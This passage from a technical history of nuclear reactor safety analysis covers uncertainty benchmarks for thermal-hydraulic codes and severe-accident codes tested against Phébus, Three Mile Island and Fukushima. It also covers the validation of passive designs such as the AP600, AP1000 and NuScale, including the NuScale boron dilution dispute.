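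Fourteen groups from eleven countries submitted calculations of L2-5 using seven codes. They divided LOFT into between 82 and 673 cells. Their peak cladding temperatures ranged from 697 to 977 °C, a spread of 280 °C, even though the test result was already known. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency puts the largest errors at 92 °C too low and 188 °C too high, which implies a measured peak of 789 °C. Prošek and Mavko give 805 °C, close to the value in the LOFT reviews, which would make the largest errors about 108 °C too low and 172 °C too high.

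The spread was smaller than in the Standard Problem on the same test some 20 years earlier. The agency credits better codes and, above all, better ways of using them. The participants also benefited from the many earlier studies of the experiment.

Next the organisers asked all the groups to change the same 15 inputs, one at a time, by the same amounts. If the codes described the same physics, each change should have shifted the peak temperature by a similar amount in every group's calculation.

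| Group and code | Largest fall in peak temperature | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| GRS, ATHLET | 93 °C | 695 °C |
| Czech group 2, ATHLET | 52 °C | 731 °C |
| Czech group 1, RELAP5 | 9 °C | 370 °C |
| CEA (France), CATHARE | 84 °C | 270 °C |

Changes to the fuel had the greatest effect, especially changes to the conductivity of the pellets and of the gap between pellet and cladding, because these control how much heat the fuel stores. Changes to the accumulators had almost no effect. Five groups found that at least one change moved the temperature in the opposite direction from most of the others. Some changes were unrealistically large and took the codes beyond the conditions for which they had been validated, so the table exaggerates the disagreement to expect in normal use. The temperature fell by 93 °C at GRS partly because the group had mistakenly raised the gap conductivity instead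 of lowering it as instructed.

For the uncertainty analysis of L2-5, each group chose its own list of inputs. The organisers had not really discussed this beforehand, but they defended it, arguing that a common list might have left out something important and that the codes contain different formulas. Some faults did not correspond to any input. A Korean group added a correction to the final temperature to allow for emergency water lost through the break and for steam binding, which its code described poorly. Other groups widened their input ranges to allow for coarse cells.

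The plant in the second half was Zion, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2009) describes as a generic four-loop reactor. Nobody has measured a large break at Zion, so the groups could compare their results only with one another. D'Auria (2008), in *Simulation of a LBLOCA in ZION Nuclear Power Plant*, reports that they broadly agreed on which inputs mattered most. He also found that the user and the code affected the response to each change as well as the basic calculation.

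In both halves, at least nine in ten groups used random sampling with Wilks' formula, and only Pisa extrapolated from past errors. The agency concluded that the methods were mature enough for licensing, but also that the differences between the results "raise concerns about the validity" of applying them to system codes. The groups disagreed because some had chosen narrow ranges for important inputs from expert opinion, without enough evidence from validation, and because their basic calculations already differed. The statistical method did not cause the disagreement, since nearly all the groups used the same one.

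An uncertainty range cannot make up for a poor basic calculation. If one group calculates a peak of 700 °C and another 980 °C, and each allows 100 °C either way, their ranges are 600 to 800 °C and 880 to 1,080 °C. The ranges do not overlap, and neither includes the measured 805 °C. The agency therefore advised analysts to worry less about the number of runs and more about the basic calculation and the evidence for each range.

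### Ranges taken from experiments

Until then, analysts had mostly taken input ranges from expert opinion. An alternative, called inverse uncertainty quantification, is to work backwards from the measurements to find the range of an input that makes the calculated results cover them. Wu and colleagues date its popularity to the last decade.

The CSNI tried this in PREMIUM, a reflood benchmark that followed BEMUSE. Participants used tests in the German rod bundle FEBA to find uncertainty ranges for the reflood formulas in their codes. They then checked these ranges against the French PERICLES tests, which came from another laboratory and used a larger, differently shaped bundle. Ranges that covered the FEBA data well often failed to cover the PERICLES data. A range fitted to one rig includes effects peculiar to that rig, such as those of the housing around the rods or the spacing of the grids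 that hold them.

One participant reported better results. Kovtonyuk (2014), in *Development of Methodology for Evaluation of Uncertainties*, varied each input and used the Fourier method to measure how far the calculation moved away from the FEBA data. This gave him a range for each input, but not a probability distribution. He then calculated reflood tests from FEBA, PERICLES and the British rig ACHILLES with RELAP5 and CATHARE2. Most of his ranges enclosed the measured peak temperature, and he concluded that the method does not depend on the code, the geometry or the conditions. The results are weak support for so broad a claim, because some ranges missed the measured value and all three rigs were bundles of heated rods. He also had to use judgement in deciding how far a calculation could be from the data.

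After PREMIUM, the CSNI had many methods but no agreed way to choose among them. In its next project, SAPIUM, specialists wrote a common procedure. An analyst first defines the purpose of the calculation, then judges whether the available experiments are adequate for it, checks the code model, derives the ranges, and finally tests them on experiments not used to derive them. The second step addresses the weakness PREMIUM had exposed, because a single rig would rarely count as adequate. A further project, ATRIUM, tests the procedure on two phenomena important in a LOCA, critical flow through a break and heat transfer from rods that have dried out. It then applies the ranges to integral tests.

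### Formulas learned by machine

Some researchers want to replace the fitted formulas with machine-learned models. The most organised effort concerns the critical heat flux, which RELAP4 had calculated poorly for LOFT. In October 2023 a Nuclear Energy Agency task force launched an international benchmark on predicting it, and the first phase drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions.

A neural network for the critical heat flux does the same job as an ordinary closure relation, but a developer cannot tell from it which physical trend it follows. Wu and colleagues list five sources of error: noise in the data, gaps in the data, use outside the range of the data, a badly chosen model, and the randomness of training. They describe use outside the data range as one of the main concerns. In their illustrations with a Gaussian process, which estimates its own uncertainty, both the error and the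 estimated uncertainty grow quickly beyond the last data point. In an earlier study, they compared three methods of estimating uncertainty in neural networks and got different ranges from the same data. The benchmark leaves uncertainty to its second phase, so the first phase does not show whether such a model could support a safety case.

### The argument over extrapolation

All of these methods estimate uncertainty from small experiments and apply it to a plant, and specialists disagree about what justifies this step.

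The Pisa method relies most openly on the premise that a code's accuracy does not depend on scale. Suppose the calculated peak temperature is between 5 per cent too low and 10 per cent too high in a set of rigs of different sizes. If the error shows no trend with size, engineers apply the same error range to the plant calculation. Bestion and colleagues found that accuracy may not depend on scale, which supports the premise. Brazilian users have applied the method in licensing to check the manufacturer's calculation for the Angra-2 plant.

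The same specialists' warning that validation is no guarantee for a plant is consistent with this finding, which covers only the rigs. The four rigs that ran the same 6 per cent break differ in volume by a factor of 15, but the plant is 48 times larger than the largest of them, so on a logarithmic scale the extrapolation to the plant is longer than the range the rigs cover.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says the Pisa method does not account for compensating errors, so engineers may extrapolate a code's accuracy in tests to the plant even when that accuracy depended on errors cancelling out.

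Its users reply that nobody has to guess which inputs are uncertain, so none can be left out. Random sampling, by contrast, can trace an uncertain result to its causes, and it can use full-size separate-effects tests for individual formulas. But it treats the equations and the cells as given, apart from whatever the analyst adds by hand.

The difficulty remains even with full-size data. When French and Swiss groups in BEMUSE set their ranges for LOFT, they left out the results from the full-size downcomer at Mannheim because LOFT was so much smaller. That was reasonable for calculating LOFT, but the ranges they tested there were not the ones a plant calculation needs. A successful LOFT analysis therefore supports the procedure for setting the ranges more than it supports the ranges themselves.

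Bestion and colleagues want analysts to include the distortions of small rigs in the uncertainty. This is hard because the dominant phenomena change from one phase of an accident to the next, so a rig that represents the plant well during blowdown may not do so during reflood. The effects of a distortion can also build up over time, and there is no agreed criterion for how much distortion is acceptable.

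The extrapolation is probably more reliable for some quantities than for others. Circuit pressure and water mass depend largely on overall balances of mass and energy, which hold at any size, and the five methods of 1996 gave similar ranges for both. The peak cladding temperature depends on local conditions, such as the uneven flow in the full-size downcomer at Mannheim, and the methods disagreed about it even for a rig at 1/48 scale.

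## From Three Mile Island to Fukushima: severe-accident codes beyond the tested range

The CSNI's thermal-hydraulic test matrices, and the uncertainty methods developed around them, apply to a core whose fuel rods are still in place. In a severe accident the rods oxidise, melt and collapse, and the analyst has to calculate how the collapsed material heats up and moves without knowing its shape.

### What changes when the core is damaged

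Above about 1,000 °C, the reaction of zirconium with steam makes uncovered rods heat up much faster:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂ + heat

Trambauer and five co-authors, who in 2000 updated the CSNI's matrix for damaged cores, put the mass of cladding in a typical 3,600-megawatt pressurised water reactor at 26 tonnes. If all of it reacted with steam, it would produce about 1.1 tonnes of hydrogen and 165 gigajoules of heat, equal to 80 minutes of decay heat at 35 megawatts. Decay heat alone warms the rods by 0.4 to 1 °C per second, and the reaction can raise the rate to 10 °C per second. The reaction stops without steam, so the amount of hydrogen depends on how much steam still reaches hot metal.

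The materials also attack one another, and many of them turn liquid far below their own melting points.

| Approximate temperature | What happens |
|---|---|
| 830 °C | The silver-indium-cadmium alloy in the control rods melts inside its steel tubes |
| 1,230 to 1,430 °C | The steel tubes fail; in reactors with boron carbide control rods, the carbide liquefies the steel around it |
| 1,760 to 1,980 °C | The cladding melts and begins to dissolve the fuel pellets |
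| up to 2,530 °C | Molten mixtures of uranium and zirconium oxide freeze again |
| 2,830 °C | Pure uranium oxide melts |

Molten metal runs down the rods and freezes lower in the core, where it blocks some of the channels between rods. Oxide mixtures freeze at higher temperatures and therefore higher up. Because steam flows around the blockage and the oxide conducts heat poorly, a pool of molten fuel can form inside a solid crust. Specialists call the period when the rods mostly keep their shape the early phase, and everything after it the late phase.

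An ordinary closure relation uses dimensions that the analyst can look up, such as the gap between rods, but no drawing gives the dimensions of debris. In a bed of spheres of diameter d, with a fraction ε of the volume left as gaps, the surface area per cubic metre is 6(1 − ε)/d. If ε is 0.4, particles 2 millimetres across have 1,800 square metres of surface per cubic metre of bed and particles 10 millimetres across have 360, so the assumed size changes the area for cooling and oxidation fivefold. Users have to choose values such as the particle size and the temperature at which rods collapse, or accept the developers' defaults. If the rods heat up by 0.5 °C per second, lowering the collapse temperature from 2,830 to 2,230 °C makes them collapse 20 minutes sooner.

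### MELCOR, MAAP and ASTEC

Western countries mostly use three codes for severe-accident analysis. Sandia National Laboratories develops MELCOR for the NRC. MAAP belongs to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research organisation. The French institute IRSN developed ASTEC. All three cover the whole accident, from the first loss of cooling to the escape of radioactive material from the containment.

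Severe-accident codes use large cells so that they can simulate days of accident time with a reasonable amount of computing time. EPRI's *Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP)* (2014) describes a comparison in which both MAAP and MELCOR divided the core of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 into five concentric rings. The core held 400 fuel assemblies, so each ring represented 80 on average.

Nearly all American nuclear utilities used the severe-accident code MAAP for the portable-equipment plans they sent to regulators, according to EPRI Journal's *Learning from Fukushima* (2015).

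### Experiments on damaged fuel

The largest planned experiment was LP-FP-2, the last test in the LOFT reactor, in July 1985. Engineers replaced the central fuel assembly with one that held 100 highly enriched fuel rods and 11 control rods, inside an insulating wall 2.5 centimetres thick that protected the rest of the core. They shut down the reactor, stopped the pumps and let the water escape. After 25 minutes the hottest fuel passed 1,830 °C, and four and a half minutes later the engineers turned on the emergency cooling. The emergency cooling quickly cooled the surfaces, but the molten centre took several hundred seconds more to cool.

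The emergency water also made steam, which reacted with the remaining metal and released more hydrogen. Operators have little choice but to add water to an overheated core, so engineers at Karlsruhe studied this effect. Between 1987 and 1993, they used tungsten heaters in the CORA rig to heat bundles of 19 to 59 rods over a length of one metre. In some of the 19 tests, they then raised a cylinder of water around the rods. By changing one condition at a time, such as control rod type or heating rate, they could see how each affected the melting. But the stiff tungsten heaters held the rods upright, so CORA was a poor guide to when fuel collapses.

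The later QUENCH rig has 21 rods with pellets of zirconium oxide in place of fuel. By 2000 the evidence from all the reflood experiments pointed to a temperature threshold for runaway oxidation. When water reached rods below about 1,600 °C, the protective oxide layer cracked and exposed fresh metal, but the reaction did not run away as it did above about 1,800 °C. Trambauer suspected that the cause was molten metal oxidising as it ran down the rods, but did not consider this fully established.

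### The Phébus tests

Neither Karlsruhe rig contained irradiated fuel, so researchers could not use them to study how radioactive material escapes. To study that release, French and European researchers used the Phébus reactor at Cadarache, in southern France. They placed a bundle of 20 real fuel rods and one control rod, each with a heated length of one metre, in a channel through the reactor's core, where fission heated the bundle. The bundle held roughly 10 kilograms of fuel, compared with 100 tonnes in a large plant. Steam carried the released material through a model of the reactor circuit into a model of the containment.

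In the first test, FPT0, in December 1993, the cladding reaction drove temperatures as high as about 2,430 °C. As the experimenters raised the power further, the fuel between the two spacer grids slumped in steps and formed a molten pool on the lower grid. This happened at about 2,230 °C, about 600 °C below the melting point of uranium oxide. Codes that assumed the fuel would stay in place until it reached that melting point would have predicted the collapse too late.

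*LWR severe accident simulation*, a synthesis of the FPT0 results, reports that some of the results did not match the calculations made beforehand and took a long time to interpret. One possible explanation was a fault in the facility. The second test, FPT1, in July 1996, used fuel already irradiated in a power reactor. As in FPT0, the fuel slumped early, and the FPT1 results removed the doubts about the facility.

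Analysts had also expected almost all the iodine to reach the containment as particles of caesium iodide, which settle or wash out of the air, but in Phébus some arrived as a gas. Gaseous iodine stays airborne longer, and part of it reacts with paint to form organic compounds that are especially hard to remove. Silver from the control rod combined with iodine in the water at the bottom of the containment and kept it there. Plants whose control rods contain boron carbide lack this benefit.

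### The melted core at Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island core was the only damaged full-size core that engineers could examine piece by piece. Its fuel began to uncover soon after the operators stopped the last pumps, 100 minutes into the accident. At 174 minutes they restarted one pump, which pushed water into the core for less than a minute. One analysis attributed about a third of the accident's hydrogen to this episode. At about 200 minutes high-pressure injection began to refill the vessel, but the molten centre of the core kept heating inside its crust. At 226 minutes the crust gave way and about 20 tonnes of molten oxide ran into the lower plenum.

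The vessel survived, and Trambauer thinks a thin layer of water between the hardened debris and the steel may have protected the wall. The fuel assemblies around the edge of the core were still standing.

Much of what specialists believe about the late phase comes from the Three Mile Island accident. The lower part of that core still held water, which froze the first melts and so helped to build the blockage. If the water level is below the core, Trambauer considers it more likely that the supporting plate fails and the whole core drops at once, at least in a pressurised water reactor. A boiling water reactor has many separate guide tubes beneath its core, so melt can run down in several places.

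### The CSNI matrix for core degradation

The CSNI issued its first matrix for damaged cores in 1996 and an enlarged version in 2000. The matrix sorts the phenomena into seven groups, from decay heat to the behaviour of debris at the bottom of the vessel. Unlike the thermal-hydraulic matrices, it relies mainly on integral experiments, because the reactions in a melting bundle are hard to separate.

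Each phenomenon was also graded by how well specialists understood it. "High" means well understood and adequately modelled. "Medium" means understood on the whole, with uncertainty outside the tested conditions or at reactor scale. "Low" means only partly understood, with rudimentary models.

| Phenomenon | Understanding in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Oxidation of zirconium in steam | high |
| Dissolving of fuel by molten zirconium | high |
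| Melt running down rods and freezing | medium |
| Shattering of the oxide layer on quenching | low |
| Collapse of fuel rods | low |
| Failure of the crust around a molten pool | low |
| Failure of the reactor vessel by creep | low |

The last two groups, which cover melt progression and debris in the lower plenum, contain 34 graded phenomena. Only three have a plain "high" grade, and fourteen have a plain "low".

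Among the integral experiments on core degradation, the writers most strongly recommended twelve tests and the Three Mile Island accident. A crust definitely failed in only three of these thirteen cases: a bundle of about 30 rods in the Power Burst Facility, a test with about 3 kilograms of debris at Sandia, and the accident itself. The writers rated the accident's boundary conditions "3", which is worse than either of the two grades their key defines, because nobody had planned the event or installed instruments to record it.

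The matrix is thin on large masses of melt for a physical reason as well. Heat transfer in a molten pool depends on the Rayleigh number, which measures how vigorously the heated liquid circulates:

Ra = gβQH⁵/(λκν)

Here g is gravity, β the expansion of the liquid per degree, Q the heat released per cubic metre, H the depth of the pool, λ the thermal conductivity, κ the thermal diffusivity and ν the viscosity. The Rayleigh number depends on the fifth power of depth, so a pool one-tenth as deep has a Rayleigh number 100,000 times smaller, all else being equal. In a reactor pool, the number reaches 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. The French BALI rig came close to these values, and other rigs reproduced the crust or two separate layers, but each rig used substitute liquids and covered only part of the problem.

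The layers matter because molten steel can float on the oxide and concentrate heat on a narrow band of the vessel wall. If a flux q enters a metal layer of radius R and thickness e from below, and all the heat leaves through the side, the flux at the wall is

q_wall = q × πR²/(2πRe) = qR/(2e)

With q at 0.5 megawatts per square metre and R at 2 metres, a layer 50 centimetres thick sends 1 megawatt per square metre into the wall. A layer 20 centimetres thick sends 2.5, more than the 1 to 1.5 that water boiling outside the vessel can typically remove. Real layers also lose heat upwards, which lowers both figures. Whether flooding the cavity around the vessel can keep it from failing depends partly on how much steel has melted, which the code has to calculate from the earlier phases of the accident.

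In the FARO experiments at Ispra, Italy, researchers poured up to 175 kilograms of molten reactor material into water, less than a hundredth of what fell at Three Mile Island. None of the pours caused a spontaneous steam explosion. In the smaller KROTOS rig, molten aluminium oxide exploded readily, while real core material exploded only weakly, and only when triggered. Nobody could fully explain the difference, which is a reason for caution about using substitute materials. Trambauer doubted that anyone could ever calculate the fall of a core in detail for every accident, and recommended using pessimistic assumptions instead.

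### Standard problems on damaged bundles

The CSNI used two CORA tests as International Standard Problems in the 1990s. For ISP-45 it chose QUENCH-06, a test run at Karlsruhe in December 2000, and began with a blind phase. Most groups calculated the slow heat-up well, but once water entered the bundle, some could not reproduce how fast the rods cooled, and others did so only with very fine cells.

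ISP-46 was based on Phébus FPT1 and covered everything from the melting fuel to iodine in the containment. Thirty-three organisations used 15 codes to submit 47 standard calculations and 21 more with their own preferred settings. *First lessons from OECD/CSNI ISP-46*, by the exercise's organisers, notes that the final report on FPT1 had become available worldwide in September 2001. The groups ran their calculations after that, so they could have consulted the test results.

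The severe-accident codes still had difficulty calculating iodine behaviour. According to De Rosa (2005), in *Thematic network for a Phebus FPT1 international standard problem (THENPHEBISP)*, the main difficulties were the gaseous iodine in the circuit and the amount of organic iodine in the containment air. The quality of the iodine results also depended strongly on how well each code had calculated the earlier release and transport.

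Sixteen organisations using eight codes took part in a later benchmark on FPT3, a test with a boron carbide control rod. They calculated the temperatures and the total hydrogen produced well. No code accurately reproduced the final state of the bundle, even when users entered the temperature at which material had first moved in the experiment. A correct hydrogen total is therefore weak evidence that a code has correctly calculated where the debris ends up.

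### One accident in two codes

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi lost their cooling and melted. Engineers used MAAP and MELCOR to estimate where the fuel had gone. Both codes reproduced the general course of pressure and water level. However, EPRI reports that for Unit 1 their simulations of the moment of vessel failure were completely different.

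| Unit 1 | MAAP | MELCOR |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the vessel before it failed | could have stayed high | fell after about 5 hours, when a steam pipe ruptured |
| Share of the core that left the vessel | about 100% | about 100% |
| State of the material | molten, 100 to 200 °C above its melting point | 56% solid, 1,580 to 1,830 °C |
| Duration of the pour | about 5 seconds | about 67 minutes |

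The figures for MAAP come from its low-pressure calculation. The difference matters because a fast, hot pour spreads across the floor and may melt through the steel wall of the containment if there is no water to cool it, while cooler, half-solid material spreads slowly.

EPRI and the US Department of Energy then had both codes calculate a simplified version of the Unit 1 accident with closely matched inputs. Engineers already knew that MELCOR typically calculated about twice as much hydrogen in the vessel as MAAP. The main cause was the codes' different assumptions about the damaged core. In MAAP, frozen melt largely closes the channels, so steam goes around the hottest region, while in MELCOR the debris stays porous and steam keeps flowing through it.

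A blockage reduces hydrogen production by diverting steam from the hot cladding. One kilogram of steam contains 0.11 kilograms of hydrogen, so if one kilogram of steam rises through hot cladding every second and all of it reacts, this yields about 400 kilograms of hydrogen in an hour. If a blockage diverts half the steam, the yield is about 200 kilograms. Steam that passes through porous debris also exits the core much hotter, which explains why the steam pipe ruptured in the MELCOR calculation. MAAP has never calculated such high temperatures in the steam lines of a boiling water reactor.

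Developers had checked both codes against similar melting experiments, all far smaller than a reactor, so agreement with those tests could not show which prediction was right. The blocked core resembles the one at Three Mile Island, but that was a pressurised water reactor with water in the lower core. Between 1993 and 1996 Sandia poured molten control-blade and cladding metal into a full-size section of the bottom of a boiling water reactor core to find out whether the metal would block it or drain away. In 2000 Trambauer reported that models still could not predict which would happen.

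The NRC later published a comparison of ASTEC and MELCOR calculations of the same simplified accident. Japanese engineers also calculated it with their own code, SAMPSON, which predicted that a large amount of hydrogen would form very quickly. Calculating the accident with more codes widens the range of predictions but does not show which is correct.

### The BSAF benchmark and the evidence from the plant

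The CSNI supported a broader exercise, the Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station (BSAF), which began in November 2012 with eight countries. Each group calculated the three accidents with its own code. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), the most important differences between the groups' first-phase results concerned where the fuel debris had ended up, how much there was in each place, and whether the vessel had been breached.

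The second phase, from 2016 to 2018, extended the calculations to about three weeks and added the release of radioactive material. Eight organisations took part for Unit 3. *Overview and outcomes of the OECD/NEA benchmark study of the accident* (Lind, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2021) compared the calculated end state with what investigators saw inside the containment. Much of the core had moved to the lower plenum, the vessel had failed there, and some debris had fallen into the pedestal, the concrete cylinder that supports the vessel. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* treats these points as confirmed but leaves open how much debris stayed in the vessel and whether the rest attacked the concrete.

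Robots that entered Unit 1 have since found that molten material eroded the floor and walls of its pedestal. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, removed the first piece of debris from Unit 2 in November 2024 and a second in April 2025. Together they weigh less than a gram, out of an estimated 880 tonnes in the three reactors. Analysts can tell from their composition which materials melted together, but they can infer little about the average composition of the debris from two grains taken from one reactor. The agency's ARC-F project continued the analysis after BSAF, and its successor, FACE, began in 2022 and is due to end in 2026.

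### Fitting an accident and predicting one

Most of the agreement between code calculations and the Fukushima records was obtained after the event, when analysts already had those records. The records are sparse because the station lost nearly all electrical power in the first hours. Analysts therefore have to assume how much cooling water reached the core, when a pipe or seal began to leak, and how large the opening was. They can adjust each assumption until the calculated pressure matches the measured pressure.

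In a containment with 6,000 cubic metres of gas space at 150 °C, 400 kilograms of hydrogen add about 1.2 bar by the gas law. Heating the water in contact with the steam from 150 °C to 158 °C raises the steam pressure by about the same amount. A code that calculates 400 kilograms too much hydrogen can therefore still match the measured pressure if its user assumes water that is 8 °C too cool, or a leak of the right size.

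*Overview and outcomes of the OECD/NEA benchmark study of the accident* presents several scenarios for Unit 1 that would all be compatible with the few measurements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary report, *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant* (2021), describes the preferred scenarios as the more likely ones that can fit the limited data. Fitting a code to the measurements is useful for ruling out scenarios and helps a clean-up team decide where to look. It gives much less reason to trust the same code on another reactor, because the adjusted values may compensate for errors in the code's physics.

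Even when analysts can adjust the inputs, fitting a code to plant data can be hard. Sandia National Laboratories acknowledged that its first MELCOR reconstruction agreed only fairly well with the plant data after analysts varied a handful of inputs.

Sandia National Laboratories reports that MELCOR 2.2 and MAAP 5.04 contain many changes prompted by analyses of the Fukushima accident and evidence from the site. These changes may well be improvements, but Aksan's definition of validation requires data independent of those used to build the model. Fukushima is therefore no longer an independent test of these versions on the points the developers changed, and Three Mile Island stopped being one long ago.

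The BSAF calculations for Unit 1 were close to a blind prediction, because the groups finished them before robots surveyed the inside of the pedestal and so could not adjust their models to the findings. The calculations indicated that molten material would attack the concrete there, and it did. Some also predicted that the attack would continue without limit, but investigators had found no evidence of that by 2024.

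## From the 1990s to 2026: new reactor designs and the ageing test record

The reactors at Fukushima melted after the station lost the electricity its cooling systems needed. Since the 1980s, designers have been developing passive plants, in which gravity, condensation and natural circulation cool the core without pumps. These plants can do without emergency power, but they rely on much weaker forces than pumps provide. The CSNI matrices of the 1990s drew mostly on rigs modelled on plants with pumps.

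### Small forces and linked systems

On 26 June 1992 Westinghouse applied for approval of the AP600, a passive design that would produce about 600 megawatts of electricity, according to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP600 Standard Design* (1998). After a small break, two core makeup tanks, full of cold borated water at the same pressure as the circuit, drain into the vessel, followed by the accumulators. Valves then open in four stages to lower the pressure almost to that of the containment, so that water from a large tank inside the containment can flow in by gravity. A heat exchanger in the same tank removes decay heat.

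For that last step, the flow W follows from

RW² = ρgH − (p_v − p_c)

where R is the resistance of the injection line, H is the height of the water in the tank above the point of injection, and p_v and p_c are the pressures in the vessel and the containment. If H is 10 metres, the water's weight supplies 0.98 bar. If the vessel is 0.8 bar above the containment, 0.18 bar remains to drive the flow. A code that calculates 0.6 bar instead of 0.8 overstates the flow by 45 per cent. If the vessel pressure is really 1.0 bar above the containment and the code calculates 0.8, the code shows water entering the vessel when none does. With a pump that can inject at 100 bar, an error of 0.2 bar would hardly matter.

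The safety systems also affect one another. The water level in the makeup tanks triggers the valves that lower the pressure, so anything that slows the draining also delays the last source of water. The accumulators discharge into the same line as the makeup tanks and can hold back the tank water while they empty. The heat exchanger cools the circuit, which delays the boiling that starts the tanks draining. A test of one tank with steam supplied from a boiler can measure how fast the tank drains, but not when the rest of the plant would interrupt the draining.

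Section 50.43(e) of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers designs that use passive or other new means of safety, or that differ significantly from water-cooled plants licensed before 1997. An applicant must show that "interdependent effects among the safety features of the design are acceptable" and have enough data to check its codes over a sufficient range of normal and accident conditions, or it can test a prototype plant instead. Applicants can use analysis rather than experiments to show that the interdependent effects are acceptable, so the rule does not guarantee that anyone will test every interaction.

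### The AP600 tests

Westinghouse tested the main components separately, including the makeup tank, the valves that lower the pressure, and the heat exchanger. Three integral facilities then tested them together.

| Facility | Country | Volume compared with the plant | Height | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPES-2 | Italy | 1/395 | full | full |
| Oregon State University (APEX) | United States | 1/192 | one quarter | low |
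| ROSA-AP600 | Japan | about 1/30 | full | full |

SPES-2 was a rebuilt version of the Italian SPES rig, and ROSA-AP600 was a modified LSTF. The NRC ran its own confirmatory tests in Japan and at Oregon State, so it did not have to rely only on the applicant's data.

The three rigs covered different parts of the accident. SPES-2 could start from full pressure, and its accumulators interrupted the flow from the makeup tanks while discharging. Engineers at Oregon State concentrated on the low-pressure phase, when the plant depends on gravity. Makeup tanks that had drained refilled there because the steam inside them condensed and drew water back in. In ROSA-AP600, cold water from the heat exchanger settled in a layer along the bottom of a cold leg. A system code that gives all the water in a cell one temperature cannot represent such a layer.

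Such tests can apply narrowly, even between similar plants such as the AP600 and its larger successor, the AP1000. The two have the same arrangement of safety systems, but the AP1000's thermal power is 3,400 megawatts, about 76 per cent higher. The NRC agreed that the AP600 codes could be extended to the AP1000, except for the fourth and last stage of the pressure-lowering valves, which open from the hot legs into the containment. Steam leaving through these valves can pull water along, a process called entrainment. That water can no longer cool the core, and the mixture is harder to push through the pipe than steam alone, so the vessel pressure stays higher and gravity injection starts later.

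Experiments on openings in the top of a horizontal pipe give the distance h over which steam can lift water from the surface below:

h ∝ W^0.4

Here W is the mass of steam leaving per second at a given pressure. With 76 per cent more steam, the valves can lift water from about 25 per cent further down. The NRC found that Westinghouse had not shown that the AP600 integral tests covered the range needed to validate the entrainment models in its two codes, NOTRUMP and WCOBRA/TRAC. It also found that NOTRUMP had no acceptable model for some of this entrainment. Tests at three integral facilities had therefore not been enough to validate the codes for a more powerful version of the same design, because entrainment depended on how much steam the core produced. Oregon State later modified its rig to represent the AP1000.

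### NuScale's rig and its borrowed data

NuScale Power's small reactor goes further than the AP600 because it has no main pumps. The core, steam generators and pressuriser are in one vessel, and water circulates naturally even at full power. A steel containment fits closely around the vessel and sits in a pool. In an accident, three vent valves open at the top of the vessel and two recirculation valves open lower down, though one of each is enough. Steam flows out and condenses on the cold containment wall, and the water returns to the vessel through the recirculation valves.

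The design grew out of an Oregon State project called MASLWR, which had its own integral rig. Choi's *IAEA Programme to Support Development and Validation of Advanced Design and Safety* describes an international exercise that the International Atomic Energy Agency based on that rig. Participants from seven countries, including NuScale and the NRC, calculated normal operation at several power levels and a loss of feedwater followed by long-term cooling. The exercise had three phases, and participants submitted the first set of calculations before the university ran the experiment in July 2011. This was a harder check than the open problems that the CSNI had often used. NuScale later used an upgraded version of the rig, called NIST-1, for its licence application.

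The rig could show whether the core stayed covered. In this design it usually does, because the containment holds all the escaping water. The boron dissolved in that water caused the trouble.

### How reviewers found the boron problem

Engineers already knew from the PKL tests on boron-free slugs that condensed steam leaves its boron behind in the core. In NuScale's reactor, steam condenses on the containment wall and the steam generators, and as this water collects in the downcomer, it dilutes what was there. If M is the mass of water below and around the core and W is the flow of condensate into it, and the same flow moves on into the core, the boron concentration C falls as

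C = C₀ e^(−Wt/M)

The original version of the reactor has a thermal power of 160 megawatts. An hour after shutdown, its decay heat of 1.6 megawatts boils about 0.7 kilograms of water per second. If M is assumed to be 10 tonnes, the concentration halves in less than three hours. The core stays safely shut down because it has gained the boron, but the danger is that something suddenly pushes the diluted water into it.

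Reviewers, not an experiment, found the problem in NuScale's application. The ACRS discussed boron dilution in the downcomer in meetings early in 2020, and on 27 February NuScale wrote an internal report on why it had missed the phenomenon, as an NRC supervisor later recounted. NRC staff had asked about boron earlier and visited the company in October 2019 to discuss it, but that work centred on how well boron mixed in and above the core. In June the committee wrote that it could not reach a final conclusion on the safety of the design until the issue was resolved. According to ACRS's *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), the fourth revision of the safety report had not analysed these events.

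NuScale had started by ranking the phenomena that mattered in its reactor, and the CSNI matrices rest on the same kind of list. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, traced the failure to this step. Lu, an NRC reviewer who formally disagreed with his colleagues' approval, wrote that the framework of the design and its analyses was already in place when the ranking was revised in 2015. The supervisor who rejected most of his objections agreed that NuScale had identified the dilution mechanisms late. A matrix can help a company find experiments only for the phenomena that the company has listed and ranked high enough.

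### The dispute over what the tests showed

In 2020 NuScale added holes to the riser, the chimney above the core, so that borated water could flow into the downcomer, and changed the conditions that open the emergency valves. According to a July NRC transcript, one ACRS member said that the changes dealt with the period before the valves open and that the concern had moved to the period after. Once the valves open, the water level drops below the holes.

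ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) estimated that the downcomer water would then lose too much boron within a few hours. The committee still recommended approval, and left the first company that wanted to build the plant to work out how operators could recover safely.

Lu thought this was not enough. He and several colleagues ran preliminary calculations in which the emergency valves opened and operators switched on one of the plant's ordinary water systems an hour later. Cold spray into the pressuriser drew diluted water through the entire core in less than 60 seconds. This would add about 21 dollars of reactivity. One dollar is enough for the chain reaction to grow within a fraction of a second. Pumping about 380 litres a minute into the containment did the same in about 15 minutes.

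He estimated that such events would damage the core between 0.33 and 33 times in a million years of operation. The figures he multiplied give 0.33 to 3.3, so his upper end is ten times too high. Even the low end is more than a thousand times NuScale's estimate of three core melts in ten billion years, which left these events out. The supervisor replied that an operator would need to deliberately take several wrong steps, and that the NRC's research office had found only one mechanism that might, in highly unlikely circumstances, cause a violent surge of power.

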